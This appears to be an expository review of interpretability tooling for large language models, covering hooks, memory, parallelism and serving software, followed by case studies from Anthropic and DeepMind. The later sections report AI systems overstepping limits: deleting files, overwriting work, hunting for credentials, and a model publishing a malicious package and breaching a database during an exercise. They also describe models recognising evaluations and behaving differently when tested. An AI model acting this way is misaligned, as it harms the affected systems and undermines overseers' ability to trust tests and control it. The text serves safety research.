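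Caching can reduce the compute an experiment needs if the patch comes after the cached part. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* stored the keys and values up to the end of the image and, for each patch, recomputed only the text after the image. Changing a token within the image would have required recomputing every later token.

Reduced precision can hide small effects. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a logit stored in bfloat16 is 20, an effect of 0.05 disappears in rounding. Rounding can also change which expert runs when two scores are close. Xu and colleagues used 32-bit numbers for their main results and report that earlier tests in bfloat16 showed smaller gains.

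Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits and changes the activations that researchers intervene on, so Ferrara never combines results from quantised and full-precision models. High precision is best for measuring small effects, but a researcher who wants to explain a deployed quantised model should confirm the main findings in that model.

### Standard interfaces and their checks

Libraries for tracing have to handle these differences. TransformerLens originally rewrote each model in a common implementation, so the same code worked on every supported model. But adding each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could introduce bugs. NNsight runs the model's original code, usually from the Hugging Face library, and lets researchers intervene on it. This preserves the model's exact behaviour, but researchers have to work with component names that vary between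 models.

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, added standard names on top of NNsight. The need for checks became clear when an update to Hugging Face's library changed what Llama and Qwen layers return. They had returned a tuple, a list-like object whose first item was the activation tensor, and now they returned the tensor itself. Code that asked for the first item would then get the activations of the first prompt in a batch, which explains how such a change could cause errors without stopping the program. When nnterp loads a model, it runs four tests:

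1. The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
2. Attention weights sum to 1, if the researcher has enabled access to them.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping layers has the expected causal effect.

These tests caught the Hugging Face change on the day it appeared. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. For example, a hook on the wrong vector could pass the first and third tests if that vector had the right shape.

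TransformerLens has since adopted a similar approach. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library would wrap Hugging Face's code through an adapter for each design, and would support 48 designs and about 9,000 models at release. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. Support for state-space and hybrid models was still a rough proof of concept, and Larson had yet to document and test the loading of quantised models.

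A hook can have the wrong label even when the library's outputs match the original model's. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the hook `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the output of the attention block and once as the residual stream after the model has added that output. These are different quantities with the same shape, and patching the second also replaces everything earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

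Reproducing a known result is a stronger test. Bayat Makou and colleagues used their nnterp-based framework to repeat the indirect-object experiments on GPT-2 small. They found the same three name movers and two negative name movers, but corrupting the signal from the S-inhibition heads had the expected effect on only two of the three name movers. Success on GPT-2 is also little evidence of how a tool handles shared keys, gated neurons or expert routing, because GPT-2 has none of them.

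Researchers can test hooks on the model they are studying. Copying an activation back into the run it came from should leave the logits unchanged, apart from rounding. In models with the standard layout, adding the value at an attention hook to the block's input should give the stream that enters the next normalisation step. If it doesn't, the hook holds something other than the attention block's output.

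## Computing systems for tracing large models

The largest open models do not fit on a single GPU, and many do not fit on a single machine. Tracing a behaviour in one of them requires enough memory for the weights and activations, and software that can access activations wherever they are stored.

### Memory for a trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2 is an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), lists 1.04 trillion parameters, 61 layers, a residual stream with 7,168 entries and 64 attention heads per layer. All layers but one have 384 experts with 2,048 neurons each, plus a shared expert. In each of these layers, every token passes through the shared expert and eight of the 384 others.

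The weights must stay in memory throughout an experiment. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take

$$1.04 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2.08 \text{ TB},$$

which fills 26 GPUs with 80 GB each. Quantisation reduces this. NVIDIA (2026) lists the same dimensions for the later Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released with four-bit weights, according to FriendliAI. Four bits per weight would come to 0.52 TB. The real figure is slightly higher, because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some weights at 16 bits. *Kimi K2.5 REAP50 INT4 W4A16* describes a copy without half of the experts that takes 288 GB, so the whole model needs roughly 580 GB. That just fits on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Open models are still growing: the model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or 5.6 TB at 16 bits.

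An activation cache stores what the model computes on one prompt. Storing a quantity with $n$ entries per token in each of $L$ layers takes $2TLn$ bytes for a prompt of $T$ tokens, at 16 bits per entry. The table gives these sizes for Kimi K2, assuming each head's output has 128 entries.

| What the cache holds | Numbers per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 437,248 | 0.9 GB | 8.7 GB |
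| Outputs of attention and MLP blocks | 874,496 | 1.7 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Outputs of single heads | 499,712 | 1.0 GB | 10.0 GB |
| Neurons of the active experts | 1,105,920 | 2.2 GB | 22.1 GB |
| Attention weights | 3,904 for each token in the prompt | 7.8 GB | 781 GB |

Without the attention weights, the cache for a 1,000-token prompt is 5.8 GB, a small fraction of the model's size. Caching 100 pairs of such prompts would take 1.2 TB, so researchers usually save only the components they plan to patch. Attention weights can take too much memory even for one long prompt, because their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. The weights for a single head take only 0.2 GB at 10,000 tokens, so studying a few heads is still practical.

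The extra memory for a backward pass depends on which gradients the researcher wants. The gradient for an activation has as many entries as the activation, so keeping all of them for the 1,000-token prompt takes another 5.8 GB. The chain rule also needs intermediate values that the cache left out, of which the gate and up factors of the active neurons alone take 4.4 GB. Attribution patching therefore adds at least 10 GB per prompt, or over 320 GB for a batch of 32.

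At 32 bits each, gradients for the weights take 4.16 TB, twice as much memory as the weights. This agrees with *Kimi K2*, which reports about 6 TB for weights and gradients together during training, spread over 256 GPUs. The training activations did not fit in the remaining memory, so the developers recomputed some of them, compressed others and moved the rest to the machines' main memory. A researcher tracing one prompt can use the same methods. They can also score the weights one layer at a time and discard each layer's gradients before going on to the next, so that the weight gradients take only about 68 GB at once.

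### How splitting a model scatters its activations

Engineers divide a large model between GPUs in several ways, which they often combine.

| Method | What each GPU holds | What a hook on that GPU can read |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every weight matrix | Some heads and neurons in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | All heads and neurons, but only in those layers |
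| Expert parallelism | Some experts from each layer | Those experts' neurons, for the tokens the router sent to them |

Under tensor parallelism on eight GPUs, each GPU would hold eight of Kimi K2's 64 heads in each layer. If heads are numbered from zero, head 13 would be head 5 on the second GPU. Code that patches head 13 has to run on that GPU and use the local number, 5.

Block outputs need more care, because each GPU computes only part of the sum. Suppose two GPUs contribute 3 and 4 to one entry of an MLP block's output, then exchange and add these numbers so that both have 7. A hook placed before the addition reads 3 or 4 instead of 7. If the hook adds 1 on both GPUs, the output rises by 2 instead of the intended 1. After the addition, each GPU has its own copy of the output, and a researcher has to change every copy, or the GPUs will continue from different residual streams.

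Pipeline parallelism is easier for ordinary patching, since a layer's clean and corrupted values are on the same GPU. Computing gradients is harder, because the backward pass has to go through all the GPUs in reverse order.

In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) built recording and steering (adding a vector to the activations) into tensor-parallel software. They ran models of up to 70 billion parameters on four 48 GB GPUs. Their system saves each new token's activations during the pass that generates it. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 33 to 42 times faster than a baseline that ran the model again for every layer, so most of the gain comes from avoiding repeated passes. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 entries, they calculate that saving 1,500 tokens takes 1.97 GB per type of activation, which matches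 the formula above.

Another solution is to let each GPU record its piece of an activation and to join the pieces after the run. DMI-Lib, a recording library from the University of Maryland, labels every piece with its layer and its GPU's position in the split. This avoids extra communication while the model runs, but the complete activation is not available in time for an intervention.

### Why fast serving software is hard to inspect

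Companies run language models with serving software such as vLLM, an open-source program that handles many users' requests at once. It generates text much faster than the ordinary research code from Hugging Face, but three of its main optimisations conflict with hooks.

vLLM forms a new batch at every step and joins the tokens of all current requests into one table. Suppose one request has a 500-token prompt and two others are each generating their next token. The first request fills rows 0 to 499, and the other two fill rows 500 and 501. A hook meant for the last token of the prompt would act on another user's request if it took the last row of the table. The rows change at the next step, so tools have to look up which rows belong to which request before every intervention.

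A forward pass runs many small GPU programs called kernels. Normally the CPU launches each kernel separately, which takes time. Serving software instead records the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it without the CPU launching each kernel. Every replay uses the same kernels, array sizes and memory addresses. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so the replay skips it. The researcher can turn recording off, which slows generation, or build the intervention into the sequence before the software records it.

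**Fused attention.** A standard implementation of attention writes the full table of attention weights to main GPU memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention, the usual replacement, computes attention in one kernel. It processes the keys in blocks, adding each block's contribution to a running total of the head's output and then discarding the block's scores. The output is the same apart from rounding, but the attention weights never reach main GPU memory, so no hook can read or replace them.

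In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) changed the attention kernel to save the large attention weights. Their version, FlashInspect, keeps a key if its share of the running total is above a threshold when the kernel first reaches it. The total can only grow, so a key's share can only shrink, and the kernel therefore keeps every key whose final share is above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and three keys have exponentiated scores of 6, 2 and 12, each in its own block. Their shares on arrival are 6/6, 2/8 and 12/20, so the kernel keeps all three. Their final shares are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and a second kernel discards the middle one.

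The attention weights for each query sum to 1, so at most five can reach 0.2, and the output grows in proportion to the length of the prompt rather than its square. On long prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, FlashInspect raised the average time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time. It is useful for finding where a head mostly attends, but not for work that needs many small weights or replaces the weights.

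### Reading a value can change the output

Even a hook that only reads can alter the computation. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with DMI-Lib in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. They placed hooks at different points in Qwen3-0.6B, ran the model on vLLM, and checked whether the output stayed bitwise identical.

| Observation point | Model in 16-bit format | Model in 32-bit format |
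|---|---|---|
| Token identities | Identical | Identical |
| Residual stream | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Altered | Identical |
| Values, head outputs and attention block output | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and weights | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| MLP input, neurons and MLP output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical | Identical |

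Recording queries and keys changes them because the software normally merges several operations into one kernel and keeps the intermediate results at 32 bits. Reading an intermediate result forces the GPU to store it, which rounds it to 16 bits. The change is small, but many components also have small effects. A researcher who records queries or keys should use the same hooks in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, so that rounding does not look like an effect of the patch.

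The attention scores are unreachable only because the model uses fused attention. Yu and colleagues switched the same model to standard attention and recorded every attention weight on a prompt about John and Mary. One head attended from each repeated name to its first occurrence, like the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small. The table can guide which hooks to check, but it covers one small model without routed experts, so a model like Kimi K2 may give different results.

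### Speed, and who measured it

Four groups have published comparisons of their own tool with others. The four tools are NNsight, DMI-Lib, vLLM-Lens and OrigaMI. vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM from the UK AI Security Institute. OrigaMI includes FlashInspect and compiles interventions into vLLM's recorded sequence.

| Who ran the test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OrigaMI's developers | Steer one layer of Llama-3.1-8B while it generates text | Added time per token: OrigaMI 1.2%, NNsight 154%, TransformerLens 443% |
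| DMI-Lib's developers | Record seven points per layer in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | Overhead: DMI-Lib 0.4–6.8%, PyTorch hooks 34–60%, NNsight 54–71% |
| vLLM-Lens's developers | Record one layer's residual stream in OPT-30B | vLLM-Lens 8 times as fast as Hugging Face code, 11 times as fast as NNsight on vLLM, 45 times as fast as TransformerLens |
| NNsight's developers | Patch Llama-3.1-8B on 32 prompts | NNsight 0.34 seconds, TransformerLens 0.33 seconds |

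In each test, the developers' own tool was the fastest or roughly tied for fastest. The large differences also come from generating text, while many tracing experiments need only one pass over a fixed prompt. Recorded execution helps most during generation because each kernel does little work, so launching it takes a larger share of the time.

A test by Yu and colleagues supports this. When they removed the part of DMI-Lib that stays compatible with recorded execution, the library's overhead in a 1.7-billion-parameter model was 22% while the model processed the prompts and 64% while it generated text. A researcher who patches heads and measures a logit difference therefore has much less to gain from fast serving software than one who steers long replies.

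Some results are already out of date. Yu and colleagues found that another plug-in, vLLM Hook, made the first token take 10 to 15 times as long to arrive, partly because it prevented recorded execution. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) now reports that version 1 keeps recorded execution and adds little overhead to generation. The vLLM-Lens developers also tested an unreleased version of NNsight, which matched their tool on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

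Recording too much data can also cancel the advantage of a fast tool. Without attention weights, the full cache for Kimi K2 is 5.8 MB per token, so a connection that carries 50 GB per second could move the records of about 8,600 tokens per second from the GPUs to main memory. Yu and colleagues reached such a limit with a small model when they recorded all 325 available points, including attention weights. DMI-Lib's overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, not far below the 807% of ordinary PyTorch hooks. Recording only some of the requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. For tracing, recording fewer components on every prompt is usually better, because dropping requests at random would break up the matched pairs.

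vLLM-Lens has the clearest results at the largest scale. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations on machines with four H100 GPUs each. This took 2 minutes with Gemma 3 27B on two GPUs and 4 minutes 26 seconds with Kimi K2.5 on 16. The 16 GPUs could not have held Kimi K2.5 at 16 bits per weight, but the released four-bit version fits. Reading the residual stream of a trillion-parameter model is therefore practical for a group with four such machines.

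### Gradients and single heads

The fast systems do not support every experiment that causal tracing needs.

| System | What it can read | What it can change | Gradients | Patching one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight on PyTorch | Inputs and outputs of every module | Any of these | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Residual stream, by steering | No | Not without new hooks |
| OrigaMI | Eight places in each layer, and large attention weights | Activations at most of these places | No | Possible with a custom kernel |
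| DMI-Lib | Almost any activation | Nothing | No | No, but it can record head outputs |

vLLM computes only forward passes, so tools that run on it cannot provide gradients. NNsight loses them too when it uses vLLM instead of ordinary PyTorch code. *vLLM-lens*, the plug-in's documentation, says that adding other hooks requires editing its source code, and recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to researchers who want more flexibility.

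OrigaMI comes closest to combining speed with interventions inside a layer. Blum and colleagues used it for nine methods that read or changed activations during generation, including one that changes values within attention. Across these methods and four models, OrigaMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%. The researchers tested steering but not patching, though a user could write a custom kernel that inserts a saved head output. But the system neither checks that custom kernels are safe to record nor isolates their memory from other interventions.

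*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight's support for gradients, weight changes and training. An earlier version of the paper reports timings for attribution patching on Llama-3-70B, using eight 80 GB GPUs and 32 examples. One library, baukit, took 2.3 seconds to patch a single MLP layer and 5.1 seconds to estimate the effects of all 80 with gradients. The other libraries tested performed similarly. At 2.3 seconds each, patching all 80 layers one by one would take about three minutes. Gradients are therefore practical at 70 billion parameters, but neither this test nor the vLLM-Lens benchmark shows how well they work at a trillion.

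A researcher can still use the two kinds of software together, first generating thousands of replies with vLLM to find prompts that produce the behaviour, then patching on a smaller set of those prompts in PyTorch. Before patching, the researcher should check that the behaviour also occurs in PyTorch, because differences in rounding can change which token the model outputs, and one different token can change the rest of the reply.

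### The gap between studied and frontier models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to see how far research lagged behind the best models. They recorded how the largest open model in each paper scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, where guessing gives 25%, even though more capable open models were already available. A later abstract from the same project, *NDIF*, describes a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and frontier systems.

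Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that computing and engineering are part of the reason. The survey is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. Researchers may choose GPT-2 small because they can compare their results with earlier work on it, or because a small model is easier to explain completely. The surveyed papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and some models had no published score, so the survey used scores from similar models. Several studies in 2026 traced models with around 30 billion parameters, which are far more capable than GPT-2 but still much smaller than Kimi K2.

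### Shared hosting and the security of weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers write experiments in NNsight on their own computers and send them to the service. An experiment on "The Louvre is located in the city of" shows the steps:

1. The researcher writes code that takes the residual stream at "Colosseum" in a second prompt, inserts it at "Louvre", and saves the logits.
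2. NNsight doesn't run the code immediately. It converts the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations with links to the places where they read from the model or write to it.
3. NDIF sends the graph to every GPU that holds part of the model.
4. The GPUs run the model and carry out each operation when the computation reaches it.
5. The service returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. In this example, the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome.

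The graph can't contain a loop, so an intervention can't use an activation from a later layer to change an earlier one in the same pass. The graph also keeps each user's changes separate from the shared model. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, lets researchers run arbitrary code, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. For Kimi K2 at 16 bits, each extra copy would occupy 26 GPUs.

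Shared hosting also avoids the wait for a model to load. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues on models with up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay. For models with about 3 billion parameters or more, it was faster than running NNsight on a dedicated cluster node. It was also much faster at patching than Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Petals sends the residual stream to the researcher, who changes it and sends it back. For 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream at one layer of Kimi K2 is 459 MB. Sending it would take almost eight seconds in each direction at 60 MB per second, the speed of their test network. NDIF makes the change on the server and can return just the logit difference.

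The same design protects the weights from theft. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposes that hosts limit how much data users can download. Legitimate experiments need very little, since the results of a million patches take up 4 MB at four bytes each. Copying Kimi K2's 2.08 TB at a limit of 1 GB per day would take more than five years. Bau argues that a vigilant host could set limits low enough that stealing the weights would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years and would be easy to detect.

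A download limit restricts some research. At 1 GB per day, a researcher couldn't download even one full activation cache for a 1,000-token prompt, and would have to analyse it on the server. The limit also addresses only direct copying. Charnock and colleagues warned that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct a model's parameters, and an attacker might learn more from well-chosen measurements than their size suggests. A host would therefore have to control which values users can request, as well as how many.

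NDIF has tested this arrangement only with open models, whose weights anyone can already download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could use the same system for proprietary models and encourage them to do so. Bau suggests neutral hosts could run such services, because model developers want to protect their weights and application developers are reluctant to share their fine-tuning data and innovations with model developers who may compete with them.

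## What tracing has shown in frontier models, and the dispute over how far to take it

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published white-box studies of models that outsiders could not have examined in the same way. The earliest, from 2023, traced a harmless skill to particular attention heads and MLP blocks. The later studies examine behaviour that matters more for safety, such as breaking into computer systems, but trace it less precisely.

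### How Chinchilla picks a letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether methods developed on models like GPT-2 small would work on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

Choosing the right letter in a multiple-choice question is a separate skill from knowing the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. The smaller versions also did no better than chance on an artificial test that required no knowledge, only matching an option to a given word fragment. The researchers therefore had to study the skill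 in the large model.

Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each of them contributed directly to the right letter's logit, compared with the average of the four letters:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{r}\Big(w_{\text{right}} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} w_j\Big)\cdot f.$$

Here $f$ is the component's output at the last token, $w_j$ is the row of the output matrix for letter $j$, and $r$ is the final normalisation factor, held at its original value. One forward pass per prompt gives this number for every component. On average over 128 prompts, 80% of the total positive effect came from 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks. The researchers then patched the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another question with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the letter from the first question.

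The heads appear to work in two stages. First, "content gatherers" attend from the last token to the text of the right answer and copy information about it to the last token. Then "correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter whichever answer was right, and most of the MLP blocks helped with only one or two letters.

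The patching result shows little about how the model decides which answer is right. The 45 components produce the answer letter, so restoring them brings the letter back, just as restoring the name movers in GPT-2 small brings back the name. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately left how the model recalls knowledge for later work. They also found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and had no satisfying explanation for this.

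They then tried to find out what the correct letter heads represent. After subtracting the averages, they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, and the keys for the four letters formed a tetrahedron. Three dimensions are to be expected, because the centres of four groups always fit into three. One hypothesis was that the dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", in which case they should work with any labels.

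Lieberum and colleagues tested this by varying the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options made no real difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, patching the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore track something partly general and partly specific to the letters A to D. The study traced the behaviour to components, but its explanation of them only partly held outside the original format.

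### Recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic later traced individual prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, but it used simpler methods to examine new models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and safety tests, describes one such examination. In 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit a harmful action, the model never took that action, but its output in more than 80% of them stated that the situation looked like a test. If the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, these results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

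Anthropic compared the model with an earlier snapshot from its training. On test scenarios, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had grown most. The researchers then looked for directions whose removal would make the model treat the scenarios as real. They used ten features from a sparse autoencoder and four directions built from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They inhibited each direction $v$ by changing the residual stream $h$ at every token:

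$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Inhibiting each of the 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Inhibiting some of them also led to harmful actions, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8% to 9%. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct, without saying that it suspected a test. The model deleted the files when a direction for "testing" was inhibited. The steered model's highest rate of harmful actions was still below that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11%.

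Strong steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to the chosen concept, so Anthropic repeated the test with ten random features of the same size. None produced a harmful action. This is good evidence that the effect of the ten chosen features depended on their content, but weaker evidence for the directions from prompt pairs, which varied in size and so had no exact match among the controls. Anthropic also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible while keeping the text coherent, so the 8% to 9% doesn't measure how much test recognition normally matters.

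Anthropic estimated its normal influence by checking whether four of the features predicted which of 1,000 unsteered replies from the earlier snapshot were harmful. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted harm only slightly better than chance. The investigation traced part of the model's good behaviour to directions in activation space, but not to the components that write or read them. Anthropic said it did not yet understand the mechanism and suggested circuit-finding methods for future work. Recognising a test might lead a model to deceive its testers, or it might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

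### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines destructive actions that early versions of the model sometimes took without authorisation, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic cut real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times while steering its activations. The steering directions came from contrasts between texts, such as stories about characters with different emotions.

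| Direction strengthened | Written reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful characters, such as "perfectionist" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. Directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive steps than before harmless ones in similar transcripts, and the other two kinds were less active. This makes it more likely that the directions influence the model's ordinary behaviour.

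Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. The steering results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if emotions changed the action directly and the reasoning changed only as a side effect. Steering the model while holding its written reasoning fixed would distinguish between these explanations, as causal mediation analysis does for components.

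Testing a feature at only one steering strength can be misleading. In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Weakening it made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic believes the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. If an effect peaks near a feature's normal strength, the gradient there is close to zero, so attribution patching, which relies on that gradient, could rank the feature as unimportant.

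Anthropic also examined how training had changed such behaviour by having both the pretrained model and the final model continue transcripts that had led to misconduct. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions had increased most during post-training (the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant), while concealment and destructive actions had decreased modestly. But Anthropic could not connect these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the features' effects also changed during training.

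Searching the training data for key phrases and commands sometimes worked better, and found examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour. Anthropic traced destructive actions to directions in activation space and the origin of some misconduct to training data, but did not trace either to attention heads or neurons. The link to the training data is also only a correlation unless someone tests it by retraining the model without those examples.

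### Claude's cybersecurity incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

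Anthropic used two activation-reading tools to check whether that reasoning matched the model's internal state. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a paragraph of text, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. On 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

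Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. The autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details, and some have an innocent explanation. For example, it described some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. Even an accurate description, like a probe's result, could not show whether the doubt affected the model's behaviour.

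The causal evidence came from editing the transcripts and letting the models continue. The table includes two of the other models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model.

| Model | Edit | What Anthropic measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical hints that the internet is real | Actions outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits, just before the next action | Stopping | 0% | 90% |
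| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopping | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target is an established business | Contact with the target | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | Contact with the target | 69% | 23% |
| Research model | Opening its reasoning with a statement that the target is real | Backing off | 5.5% | 100% |

The hints in the first row raised the share of Mythos 5's continuations that described the target as possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change. Its talk of a simulation therefore does not explain well why it continued. A line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, but in 22% of continuations the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

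Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and its behaviour depended on whether it appeared to have permission. These experiments traced the models' behaviour to features of the prompt, which required editing transcripts and resampling but not access to activations or weights.

The edits also provide good material for white-box tracing that goes beyond Anthropic's main white-box tools in this assessment, which only read activations. Anthropic could compare Mythos 5's activations when the reminder comes just before an action with those when it comes three turns earlier, then patch activations between the runs at matching token positions to find where the reminder loses its influence.

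Anthropic found no single cause in training. It compared two versions of the model trained from the same earlier checkpoint, one with more training on respecting boundaries. That version had a median score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. The median was 4 for the final Mythos 5 and 6 for the shared checkpoint. This suggests that a change in training can reduce biased reasoning even when nobody knows which components produce it.

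### DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that suit its skills and that it thinks must be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the eventual goal.

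*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. It still allows for projects driven by curiosity, because they can be very effective, but warns that they can also get sidetracked. It suggests giving them a time limit and checking the result on a proxy task.

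Neel Nanda, who leads this team, was also an author of the Chinchilla study. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gives the work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example of simple steering working better than complex methods.

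That investigation shows that researchers can learn something important about a model's safety without finding a circuit. It is weaker evidence that simple methods are better. Anthropic used autoencoder features alongside the simpler directions and left circuit-finding for later, so nobody knows what a circuit analysis of the same behaviour would have added.

Anthropic has also applied interpretability to current safety problems in its new models, often without tracing a full mechanism. While training Mythos Preview, for example, it used features to flag suspicious transcripts. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing drew attention to a task in which the model had emptied files instead of deleting them, because a bug had left it without a deletion tool. Anthropic did not need to explain how the model produced the feature to find the faulty task.

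Anthropic recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release. Such an audit succeeds if it finds a problem in time to act on it. The record so far is mixed by that standard, since Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that of Mythos 5.

### The case for complete mechanisms

One objection is that nobody can predict which basic research will be useful. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have foreseen the effects of their theories, especially before inventing them, and warns against considering only plans that seem likely to work within ten years. The objection is a reason to fund some open-ended research, but it applies to almost any field and doesn't show that complete mechanisms are within reach.

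*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the new approach measures success. Interpretability has to beat black-box methods on the same tasks, even though it takes extra work that they avoid. Research then survives by scoring well, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. Suppose a monitor based on a circuit catches 90% of deceptive replies, while a second model that only reads the replies catches 92%. The circuit has failed on the proxy task, but someone seeking a complete mechanism would still value it if it showed which deceptive replies both monitors would miss.

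The same critique argues that natural language autoencoders fail both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. Evidence from the Mythos 5 incident supports the concern about understanding. But a tool with these faults can still be useful for deciding which transcripts to investigate.

A better argument for complete mechanisms is that the pragmatic investigations left questions unanswered. Anthropic could not determine whether Mythos 5's talk of a simulation was genuine or a rationalisation. Answering that requires knowing which internal states produced the words and which produced the actions, and a readout doesn't show that. Features can also change their effects during post-training, so a monitor or steering direction that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, and researchers who don't know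 why it works can't predict when it will fail.

Proxy tasks also become less reliable if models recognise them as tests. The Sonnet 4.5 investigation, which Nanda cites in favour of the pragmatic approach, found evidence that recognising tests improved the model's behaviour. A team that judged its methods only by scores on proxy tasks could mistake better recognition of tests for better behaviour.

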